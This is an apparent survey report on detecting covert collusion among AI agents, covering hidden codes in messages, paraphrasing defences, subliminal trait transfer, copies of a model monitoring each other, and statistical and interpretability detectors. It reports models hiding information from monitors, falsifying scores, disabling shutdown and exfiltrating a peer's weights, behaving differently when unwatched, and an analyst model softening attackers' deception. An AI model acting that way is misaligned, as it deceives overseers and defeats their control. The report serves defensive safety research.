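Suppose the message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gap is 40 − 10, or 30 percentage points, so three-quarters of the message's usefulness is available only to the receiver. If both improved by 40 points, the gap would be zero. The message might still be very informative, but any capable reader could use it.

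The experiment with the security updates fits this definition well. The experienced receiver was right 98.8% of the time with the sender's updates, but only 27.5% of the time with a standard reply instead. A newcomer given the same updates did no better than chance. The gap is roughly 70 percentage points, even though the monitor had approved every update.

This approach doesn't require knowing what ordinary text looks like. That is very hard to establish for a model's chain of thought, because models reason in very different styles, and a developer collecting samples of innocent reasoning would first have to know which samples were innocent. Strange wording is also a poor sign of a hidden message, since training can make a model's reasoning look odd even when it hides nothing.

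Anwar and colleagues tested their measure on models they had trained to conceal parts of their reasoning. The gap between the receiver and the sentinel was close to zero when both were the same model. When the sentinel had no training in the code, 92% of the useful information was usable only by the receiver. A sentinel given more time to think sometimes worked out the code by itself, which narrowed the gap.

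A gap can also appear because the sentinel is a weaker model, so the auditor should compare several sentinels. The auditor must also choose a task that the hidden content would help with. A message about a break-in, for example, might not improve answers to a mathematics problem. A receiver that realised it was being tested could pretend not to understand, or save the information and use it after the test had ended.

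*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) proposes a test that uses records of what the agents did and doesn't need a special task. The auditor takes a message, rewords it without changing its meaning, and runs the receiving agent again from the same point. The agent should behave much as before unless it was responding to a code in the wording. The auditor then repeats the test with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the public history but none of the receiver's private instructions or notes.

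In a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, two of the sellers sometimes shared a secret code. When they did, rewording one's messages changed the partner's behaviour much more than an outsider's. The difference was 0.59 on a scale where 1 would mean that the partner's behaviour changed completely and the outsider's not at all. In markets with no code, the difference was close to zero, even when the sellers colluded openly. Monitors that read only the messages did badly. One read a single seller's messages and reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. Another read all the sellers' messages and wrongly reported collusion in nine of the ten markets that had none.

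The agents in this test did not know about it, and the experimenter had given them their code. A pair that expected such a test might prepare for it. The auditor also needs full records and access to the same model. That is realistic for a developer that runs both agents, but much less so when the agents belong to different companies. The test also can't detect a code that depends on what a message means, because rewording the message doesn't change its meaning.

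### What rewording removes, and what it costs

The same rewording can serve as a defence if a trusted model rewrites every message before it arrives. Unlike the passive warden in Cachin's theory, this warden rewrites each letter in his own words and delivers only that version, which destroys anything that depended on the prisoners' exact wording.

Earlier work, as Denamganaï summarises it, gives mixed results on paraphrasing as a defence. Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing limited the schemes they built to about three bits per kilobyte of text, enough to pick one of eight options in roughly 1,000 characters of English. At that rate, a transcript of a million characters could still carry about 3,000 bits. Mathew and colleagues trained models against paraphrasers and found that a receiver could still recover a single hidden bit more than 90% of the time.

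Dineen and colleagues let ten pairs of Sol agents learn to communicate, then had another copy of Sol rewrite the final updates. The receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. In three new games, they rewrote every update from the start. The pairs learned more slowly, but by the end the receivers were right 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the time, compared with 100% for all three matching pairs without rewriting.

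A test may therefore overstate how well paraphrasing works in regular use if it adds paraphrasing only after agents have learned to communicate. The three games are a small sample, but they show that agents can adapt to a paraphraser without knowing how it works, as long as they get feedback.

The rewriting also damaged the honest content. The researchers judged that only 28 of the 160 rewritten final updates faithfully restated an update that the report supported. One rewrite, for example, described available logs as being under active review. In the 28 faithful cases, the receiver's correct answers fell from 28 to 12, so paraphrasing disrupted the channel even when it kept the facts. A company that relied on the updates would have to weigh this benefit against the errors in the other updates and the time and computing power needed to rewrite every message.

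Even a perfect paraphraser could not remove all hidden information from messages. Motwani and colleagues prove that under ideal paraphrasing, the most that agents can hide depends on how much freedom they have in what to say. If several messages with different meanings would all be reasonable, the choice between them can carry information, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that choice. A paraphraser that also changed the meaning could close this channel, but it would need to know a lot about the task to avoid disrupting the work.

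Paraphrasing can also make hidden content readable to a monitor, which is more useful than destroying it if the aim is to find out what the agents are doing. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to narrow the steganographic gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap by learning to reveal the hidden information so that the sentinel could use it too. So far this has worked on a simple task with a model that the researchers had taught to use a code. It is unclear how well it would work on a code that nobody knew about.

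Anthropic has used paraphrasing to check whether training has taught a model to hide part of its reasoning. It paraphrases the model's chains of thought, trains one copy of the original base model on the paraphrased versions and another on the unaltered ones, and compares their performance. If the copy trained on the unaltered text performs better, the wording may have contained something useful that the paraphraser removed. Anwar and colleagues point out that the difference could have other causes, such as the paraphraser dropping legitimate steps. Finding no difference is also hard to interpret, because hidden content might survive paraphrasing or the copy might fail to learn how to use it.

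### Traits that pass without a message

Models can also influence each other through text when neither is trying to communicate. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, removed anything that might refer to the trait, and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports in its summary of that work that harmful traits could pass in the same way.

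The effect usually requires the two models to have a common origin. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defines it as a transfer between models that start out identical. An instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. To learn to imitate those numbers, the student has to reproduce the changes. Because it began as a copy of the teacher, it can do this by becoming more like a model that loves owls. The trait passes as a side effect of training, without the teacher choosing to send anything or the student reading a hidden message.

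van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in two models that anyone can download. In the most striking case, a student whose teacher had instructions to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student with an ordinary teacher. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's number lists from those of a control group, and it did barely better than chance. But the effect varied widely between traits, and a third model, Ministral 8B, was almost immune.

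Paraphrasing doesn't reliably stop one model from passing a trait to another through unrelated text. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models that preferred a particular animal reword ordinary sentences on other subjects, with strict checks that the meaning stayed the same. Student models trained on the results became up to 19 percentage points more likely to name that animal, though the effect was strong for only two of the five animals. The preference for dolphins passed almost as strongly when the original sentences insulted dolphins. The paraphraser was the source of the trait in these experiments, so a developer that rewrites text with a biased model could spread the bias while trying to remove it.

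Evidence also suggests that subliminal learning is fragile. Many of the experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small addition to it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead. The effect also depended heavily on context. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA explains the original results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

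Models with different origins aren't fully protected either. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which biases passed between different families of models through a set of concise answers. Unlike the transfer between copies, this appears to rely on faint traces of meaning in the text, but the defences the team tried could not reliably detect it.

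Subliminal learning changes a model only through training, so two payroll agents could not use it to exchange plans while they work. It matters more as a way for instances to come to share an aim. Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, so an unwanted trait could reach every copy of a new model through data that looked harmless to anyone who checked it. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers track which model produced their training data and test that model directly for unwanted traits.

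## Can a model be trusted to watch its own copies?

If every copy of a model had an unwanted trait, so would any copy that a company uses as a monitor. At the payroll firm, for example, a fifth copy might be monitoring the other four. In what researchers call untrusted monitoring, the monitor may itself be misaligned, and it is often a copy of the model it watches.

OpenAI monitors its own agents this way. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by a member of its staff, reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time, monitored 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor read everything the agent had read and done, including its chain of thought, and the system sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. The monitoring caught agents that had called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, but it had found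 no sabotage or scheming.

Developers use strong models as monitors because a weak one may not understand what a strong agent is doing. Anthropic reports that monitors based on Claude Opus 4.5 work better than earlier ones based on Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. But a reader of the OpenAI post objected that a model that started scheming could just not report itself. The post's author agreed that OpenAI should watch for collusion, but preferred to rely mainly on the strongest models. One reason was that most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees comes from an obsession with completing the task. A monitor with the same obsession would presumably try hard to find misconduct, since that is its task.

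A copy can fail as a monitor for different reasons. It may share the agent's blind spots, so that neither recognises a dangerous change. It may judge other copies too leniently. Or it may understand what the agent is doing and deliberately cover for it. There is good evidence for shared blind spots, and for leniency in some settings. The evidence for deliberate cover comes from staged tests in which the models had no joint plan to protect.

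### What a second check adds

Suppose the payroll firm uses two checks, and each misses 10% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action only 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each misses alone. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 bad actions, of which the first check always misses 100.

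| Share the second check misses alone | Correlation with the first check's misses | Bad actions that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 55 |
| 10% | 1 | 100 |
| 20% | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 |

A manager who wrongly assumed that the checks were independent would expect 10 bad actions to get through, but 55 would. In the last row, a poor monitor misses half of all bad actions, but its misses are unrelated to the first check's. It adds slightly more protection than a good monitor whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first check's. This comparison ignores false alarms, which a poor monitor will probably raise more often.

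### How alike are models' mistakes?

Two accurate models will usually agree because both are usually right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't mean that they have the same blind spots. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. They will therefore match on 82% by chance. A measure called error consistency removes this effect:

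k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two checks each miss 10% of bad actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both succeed on 85.5% of bad actions and both fail on 5.5%, so they agree on 91%. Independent checks with the same miss rate would agree on 82%, so k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure in two ways. The refined version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model gives two options 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ but their predictions are almost identical. A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

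They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) more simply measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

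These comparisons with random choice may overstate how alike the models are, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would attract people too. This matters less for monitoring, because if faulty code looks right to most models for any reason, a second model will often approve it as well. A bigger limitation is that multiple-choice questions test knowledge, so neither study directly measures how often models miss the same misconduct.

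Shared mistakes can also look like favouritism. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The link was weaker but remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

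A judge can do this without recognising a related model, because it will mark a wrong answer correct if it shares the error, whoever wrote the answer. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer that it mistakes for a wrong one. The same problem would affect a weak monitor of a strong agent.

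Shared blind spots matter most when the agent doesn't realise that it is doing harm. If the agent knows its change is harmful, an equally capable copy should be able to recognise the harm too, though it might not report it.

### Going easy on its own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether ten models judge an action differently when they have just taken it themselves. In some tests, the model rated its action in the same response or when asked a follow-up question. In the baseline, it rated the same action in a new conversation, where the action appeared as material from the user.

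Models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct when the conversation implied that they had taken them. In a coding test, the baseline monitor scored a working change above a failing one in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 89% when the model rated its code in the same response, and to 92% when it did so in answer to a follow-up question. In another test, some models followed instructions planted in the files and wrote insecure code. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve that code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at nine or ten out of ten in a new conversation, but at zero right after leaking them.

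Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Scores stayed within about half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the instructions named the same model, another model or nobody as the author. The bias came mainly from the model's place in the conversation, and extra reasoning did not reliably remove it.

This is fairly good news for the payroll firm, because its reviewing agent is a separate instance with its own context. The bias would matter more if the firm asked each agent to approve its own change at the end of a task. That arrangement is tempting because it is simple and lets the computer reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. Moving the transcript to a new context largely avoids the bias, but the computer then has to process the transcript again.

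The bias is also easy for developers to miss. It was usually much weaker when models rated work by other models or people, so a monitor can do well on a standard set of examples and worse on its own work. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and could not establish how much the bias matters over long runs. But the bias complicates the search for scheming, because it can make a monitor appear to protect an agent without planning to.

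Anthropic has tested for a related bias by telling Claude models that they were grading their own work. In February 2026, it reported that Sonnet 4.5 modestly favoured itself on ambiguous questions, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed practically no favouritism. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of a later Anthropic system card, reports that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview favoured work attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points out of ten, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed measurable favouritism. These results suggest that the strongest models don't favour work just because it carries Claude's name. They are weak evidence about the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, because stating who wrote the work barely affected that bias.

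### Sol reads the transcripts of an attack it took part in

This problem arose in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the transcripts. The Sol agents often managed large groups of helpers, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Some of the analysis agents' mistakes were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified tool calls missed some that were made by the agent that had founded the message board.

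Other mistakes made the attackers look more innocent than they were. METR found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent had described the malicious code change as routine diagnostics, and Sol's account of the change did not spell out the deception. METR calls that account substantially misleading and worries that other anecdotes Sol chose and summarised may also be too charitable.

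It is less clear that Sol was protecting its own kind. Most of the attackers were instances of the other model, and METR suspected that Sol might also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Both tendencies could come from taking transcripts at face value. Someone could test this by giving the same transcripts to another developer's model and having people check a sample of the disagreements between the two accounts. METR's report doesn't include such a comparison.

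The investigators noticed no specific lie by Sol, but they were not confident they would have detected one. Sol had already cooperated with other agents on activity it knew was unwanted, and METR thought reading about this cooperation might make Sol more likely to collude. The investigators tried to check Sol's work by hand, but short passages were hard to understand without a lot of context, and the analysis was long and hard to follow.

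This uncertainty affects some findings more than others. Sol usually found the most important messages and pieces of reasoning, but the investigators could read those themselves. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people depends more on Sol, because it comes from searches that found few examples. METR says it would have struggled to tell if Sol's analysis was misleading here.

METR believes a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But people could not have completed a similar investigation in the six days available, so the investigators had to choose between an analyst they couldn't fully trust and a much smaller investigation.

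### Would a monitor deliberately cover for another model?

The closest evidence comes from tests of peer-preservation, in which a model acts to protect another from being shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, a model scored 20 answers by another agent, which would be shut down if its total was too low. The answers were bad enough that honest scoring would fail the agent. Nobody asked the model to protect the agent, and the model learned about their past work together from company files, its instructions or a memory summary.

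All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. Some gave it false scores, disabled the shutdown or copied its model files to another server. They did so more often when written records described it as a cooperative partner, and in some cases the rate reached 99%. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) adds that some models appeared to grade honestly when they thought people were watching, but acted differently when they thought nobody was. A monitor that did this could pass an obvious test and still be unreliable in ordinary use.

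However, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, suggests that loyalty to other AI systems was not the cause. It repeated the tests on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship, and found the same general pattern, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across the four models in this comparison, protection of the human and the AI agent did not differ significantly. The models may have been reluctant to cause serious harm to anyone they had worked with, but the study didn't establish why.

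In at least some cases, these models broke the rules knowingly. In 99% of the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning included both an acknowledgement of a conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead, as classified by another model, GPT-4.1-mini. This is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than a lenient score would be. Someone who read the evaluator's chain of thought could also have caught many of these cases.

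A typical monitor has less reason to protect an agent than the models in these tests did. The payroll monitor wouldn't normally have a friendly history with the reports agent, or know that a low score would end the agent's existence. The firm could keep such information out of the monitor's context, although a capable model might guess some of it. The tests also didn't involve a wider plan, so they don't show whether copies with a shared misaligned aim would protect each other to achieve it.

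Anthropic looked for collusion more directly and judged it unlikely. In February 2026 it reported that its researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts in which Claude models graded or monitored Claude Opus 4.6. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by methods that didn't depend on the models' scores, such as random sampling. They found few important misses and no sign that a monitor had deliberately changed a score. Anthropic also ran a few tests in which a misaligned monitor might have an incentive to ignore another instance's bad behaviour, and found nothing concerning.

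The random samples are the best part of this evidence, because a colluding monitor couldn't have kept those transcripts from the researchers. The staged tests are weaker because they were small and another Claude model, Opus 4.5, did most of the grading. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of a later assessment, in which evaluators from largely the same family might agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", but it attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests and doesn't mention collusion by monitors.

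### Choosing a different monitor

The payroll firm could use a monitor from another developer. A different model is less likely to have the same faults, and none of the agents would be copies of it. But the benefit may be limited. Kim and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for factors such as accuracy, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. Having the same basic design added about eight more on Hugging Face. Most of the similarity therefore remained when the developers differed. The firm would also have to show its transcripts to a second provider or run another model itself. An AI developer might be unwilling to let a competitor's model read its research.

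Another option is to use an older or weaker model as the monitor. Developers have had longer to study it, and it may be less able to deceive convincingly. Its mistakes may also overlap less with a strong agent's, since Kim and colleagues found that models' agreement on wrong answers rises with their accuracy. But it will miss more, particularly when the agent's work is hard to understand. In the discussion of the OpenAI post, a reader also pointed out that some older models cost more to run than newer ones, and that small models trained on a larger model's output might inherit its misalignment.

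OpenAI combines the two approaches. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, several monitors, including older models, read each transcript. Even a fairly weak extra monitor can be useful if it catches things the main monitor misses. But OpenAI has to measure how much the monitors' misses overlap, and should include the monitored model's own work in that test. Otherwise, it could run three monitors and get little more protection than from one.

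People can provide a more independent check, but only if they read some transcripts that no monitor has flagged. A person who reviews only alerts can correct false alarms but will never find what the monitors missed. Reading a random sample of transcripts solves this problem for common failures but works badly for rare ones. Suppose one unflagged transcript in 1,000 contains serious misconduct. Someone who reads 50 at random has about a 5% chance of seeing a case. For a 95% chance, people would need to read about 3,000, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each, and far longer if the transcripts were as long as those in the Hugging Face case. The reader must also recognise the misconduct, which is hard if the transcript contains only one harmless-looking part of a plan.

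AI safety researchers are also studying protocols for using monitors that may collude with the agents they watch.

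## Can a joint plan be found by looking at many agents together?

A weak sign of trouble can be strong evidence when it appears in many related transcripts, even though it proves little in one. Suppose the payroll firm now runs 1,000 agents, and its monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score. Scores for innocent work have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for parts of a joint plan have the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.5, so most of them look innocent.

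If the firm accepts false alarms on 1% of innocent agents, the monitor flags scores above 2.33 and catches an agent that has a part in the plan only about 3% of the time. If the firm instead averages the scores of 16 agents that all have a part, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is divided by the square root of 16, which brings it down to 0.25. The threshold for a 1% false alarm rate drops to 0.58, and the monitor catches the group about 37% of the time. With 64 agents, it catches the group about 95% of the time.

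The firm could instead check the 16 agents separately and raise an alarm if any of them passes a stricter limit. With the same 1% chance of a false alarm for the whole group, this would catch at least one agent only about 5% of the time.

These figures assume that the scores vary independently, which is unlikely for agents that share a model and a code base. A faulty test server could make all of them behave oddly on the same morning. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the monitor catches the 16 agents about 14% of the time instead of 37%. Adding more agents helps little. The detection rate is 20% for 64 agents and can never pass about 23%, because averaging doesn't remove variation that all the agents share. If the firm keeps the old limit because it doesn't know about the correlation, its false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 7%.

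Pooling also works only if the parts look at least slightly suspicious. If they look exactly like honest work, the monitor needs evidence about how the transcripts relate to each other, such as one agent unlocking a folder that another has just filled with bank details.

### Which agents belong together?

The firm doesn't know which of its agents have a part in a plan. If it pools the scores of all 1,000 agents and only 16 are involved, the scores of the other 984 obscure the signal, and the monitor catches the plan about 2% of the time, which is worse than checking one involved agent alone. The firm also can't check every possible group of 16, because there are about 4 × 10³⁴ of them.

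If a group's score is the sum of its members' scores, a computer can find the most suspicious group by ranking the agents and taking the top 16. This group will usually be innocent, because the 16 highest scores among 1,000 innocent agents average about 2.5 by chance, five times the average for agents in the plan.

Testing many groups creates the same problem. A firm that tests 1,000 innocent groups at a 1% false alarm rate should expect ten false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm near 1%, it must require much stronger evidence before flagging any group, so it misses more real plans. The table assumes that the scores are independent and that the tested group contains exactly the agents in the plan.

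| Groups tested | False alarm rate allowed for each | Chance of catching a plan with 16 agents | Chance of catching a plan with 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 4% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 40% |

The firm therefore needs good reasons to group agents before it looks at their scores. It could start with agents that edit the same files, since they could combine their work without exchanging messages. Shared accounts and passwords are stronger evidence if the agents were supposed to have separate ones. Agents that repeatedly act just after one another may also belong together, though ordinary schedules produce this pattern too. The firm could also group agents by purpose, for example all those whose work affects access to bank details, even if they have never touched the same file.

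METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much the findings can depend on which transcripts investigators examine together. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. It later searched for every transcript that contained the name of the main message board and the prefix agents put on their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, and the investigators substantially revised their account. To check for gaps, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

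This search was easy because the agents had used one place and one prefix, and the investigators already knew both. It would have missed agents that communicated only elsewhere. METR found some exchanges on other services, although they appeared to be a small minority.

A monitor that checks the same group every hour is also running many tests. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* explains how to do this without accumulating false alarms. The monitor starts with an evidence total of 1. After each check, it multiplies the total by a factor that is high if the agents look suspicious and low if they don't. For innocent agents, the factor must average no more than 1, whatever has happened so far. Ville's inequality then guarantees that innocent agents have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a total of 100, however often the monitor checks. If a real plan raised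 the total by 50% at each check, the total would pass 100 at the twelfth. However, the monitor usually needs more evidence than it would for a single test at a fixed time. The paper leaves large-scale testing to future work.

### Comparing what agents say with what they do

Regulators who look for price-fixing often start with outcomes, such as suspiciously stable bids. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* similarly recommends checking agents' prices, task results and use of resources, and also monitoring their messages, tool use and stored notes. *Colosseum* tests whether outcomes and messages point to the same agents.

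Its agents divide up work in a simulated hospital, a software team or a meeting schedule, discussing their plans over several rounds before they act. Because the researchers wrote the scoring rules, they can calculate each agent's regret, which is how many more points it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else did the same as before. They then subtract the average regret of a suspected group from that of the other agents. If the group's average regret is one point and the other agents' is four, the group has an advantage of three points.

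Separately, GPT-5.4 reads the agents' messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. The final rating is the average of its ratings under three versions of the instructions.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they use it against the others. The baseline was the same tasks without the channel. The researchers tested 19 models this way, and also ran a version in which they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

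| What the pair received | Models whose pair gained an advantage over the baseline | Models whose message rating rose by at least one point |
|---|---|---|
| A private channel | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| A private channel and an instruction to favour the pair | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row is weak evidence that a private channel alone leads to collusion. If the channel had no effect on actions, about half the models would still gain an advantage by chance, and there would be about a one-in-three chance of 11 or more doing so. The average gain across all models was 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true average could easily be zero.

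Message ratings did rise reliably, by an average of 0.51 points. But a rating of 1 means only very weak hints of collusion, and the baseline had no private messages for the judge to read. In one example from a private channel, an agent tells its partner which job it wants and suggests they avoid choosing the same one, which a manager would probably welcome. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another way to talk.

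They also retested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 versions of the task instead of ten. This time the private channel gave the pair a clear advantage, averaging 2.18 points. But they had picked this model because its first result was high, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

Models whose message ratings rose more did not tend to gain a larger advantage. Some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without saying anything the judge found suspicious. A monitor that used only messages would flag the first group and miss the second. One that used only outcomes would do the reverse, and would also flag agents that were just lucky.

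The message judge seems roughly as reliable as one human rater. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts, and the judge agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual rater did. But with so few transcripts, the test could have missed a moderate difference between the judge and a human rater. A smaller model used as the judge gave lower ratings and found less collusion.

When the researchers told agents in the hospital to favour their own group, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies succeeded more reliably than groups of ordinary departments. Some of the groups with the supplies agent gained an advantage while the hospital as a whole performed about as well as usual, so a manager who monitored only total performance would have seen nothing wrong. A joint monitor therefore needs to compare groups of agents with one another, and it makes sense to start with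 those that control something the others need.

*Colosseum* avoids the hardest part of the search because the researchers already know which agents are in the group. A team of six has only 15 possible pairs, so a monitor could check them all, but checking every possible group quickly becomes impractical as teams grow. The method also requires a way to score every way the work could have been divided, which the payroll firm doesn't have for its software. The firm could compare similar weeks of work instead, but it would have to decide whether a difference came from collusion or from harder tasks.

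### Agents with different owners

The *Colosseum* researchers ran every agent in their experiments. But on an online market, each agent might belong to a different company, and nobody would have access to all the models or their private instructions. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) presents a detector for this situation. Its main example is a purchasing platform where suppliers' agents secretly agree who will win each contract and at what price. Every bid looks reasonable by itself, and no agent breaks its own company's rules.

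The detector uses only what an outsider could observe, and combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether an agent's messages help to predict outcomes, such as the next winner, over many runs
- whether the results depend on which agent is which, more than they would if someone shuffled the names
- whether the wording differs from that of ordinary messages on the same subject
- whether the timing of messages and actions has an unusual pattern
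- whether the agents use their tools in an unusual order or with unusual inputs

Suppose four equally matched suppliers compete for 12 contracts. If each contract is an independent draw, the chance that they take turns winning, in the same order each round, is about one in 700,000. Someone who reads the bids for a single contract cannot see the rotation. But a rotation can also have an innocent cause, since a supplier that has just won a large contract may be too busy to bid low for the next. The detector therefore has to learn which patterns occur in honest markets.

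Ghanem sets the limit using control runs in which the agents have no incentive to collude. He chooses the score that only 1% of these runs exceed, to allow false alarms in 1% of honest cases. He also plans to test a rate of 0.1%, but a developer would need thousands of control runs to set that limit with any precision. The limit could be wrong if honest behaviour later changed, perhaps because a supplier switched to a new model.

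The planned tests cover a purchasing market, a group of agents that review one another's work, and a shared programming project. Ghanem would compare his detector with random guessing, a language model that reads the transcripts, earlier detectors (including one based on *Colosseum*), a search for unusual patterns in who interacts with whom, and a defence that rewords messages. He would also compare it with a detector that has access to the models' internal activity, to show how much outsiders lose without that access. The colluding agents would adapt to the detector, which makes the test much harder than looking for a fixed code.

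Ghanem labels every figure in his results tables as an illustrative placeholder that real measurements must replace, so the study doesn't yet show how well the detector works. It is useful for its design and for a theoretical limit that doesn't depend on those figures.

The limit builds on Cachin's measure of how far messages that hide something differ from ordinary ones. Let α be the false alarm rate and ε this difference, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Any detector that relies on the same observations must satisfy

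share of collusion caught ≤ α + √(ε/2)

If ε is 0.005 and the false alarm rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 6% of cases. This limit holds however good the software is, but more evidence can raise it. If the agents make 100 independent decisions that each add 0.005, ε grows to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. A market operator that combined records from many rounds could therefore do much better than one that judged each round separately. A real detector might still fall well below the limit.

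The formula also shows how much the operator loses by seeing only part of the record. If it sees a random quarter of the messages, and each message contributes independently, ε falls to a quarter of its value and the square root falls to half. In the example with 100 decisions, the limit drops from 51% to 26%. Ghanem suggests giving agents stable identifiers so that a detector can link their records across sessions and add up evidence that is too weak in any single session.

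### Signs inside the models

A developer that runs its own models can look for collusion in their internal activity as well as in their text. As a model reads and writes, it turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany a particular behaviour, such as deception. It can be as basic as a weighted sum, where a high total means that the activity resembles the examples of deception used to train the probe.

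*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* extends this method from one agent to a group. The researchers trained probes on simulated committees in which four agents voted between two options. In some runs, two agents first met in a private channel and had instructions to steer the vote without revealing their plan. The 50 scenarios covered 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. The probes learned to tell the colluding agents from the honest ones, and then gave every agent a score.

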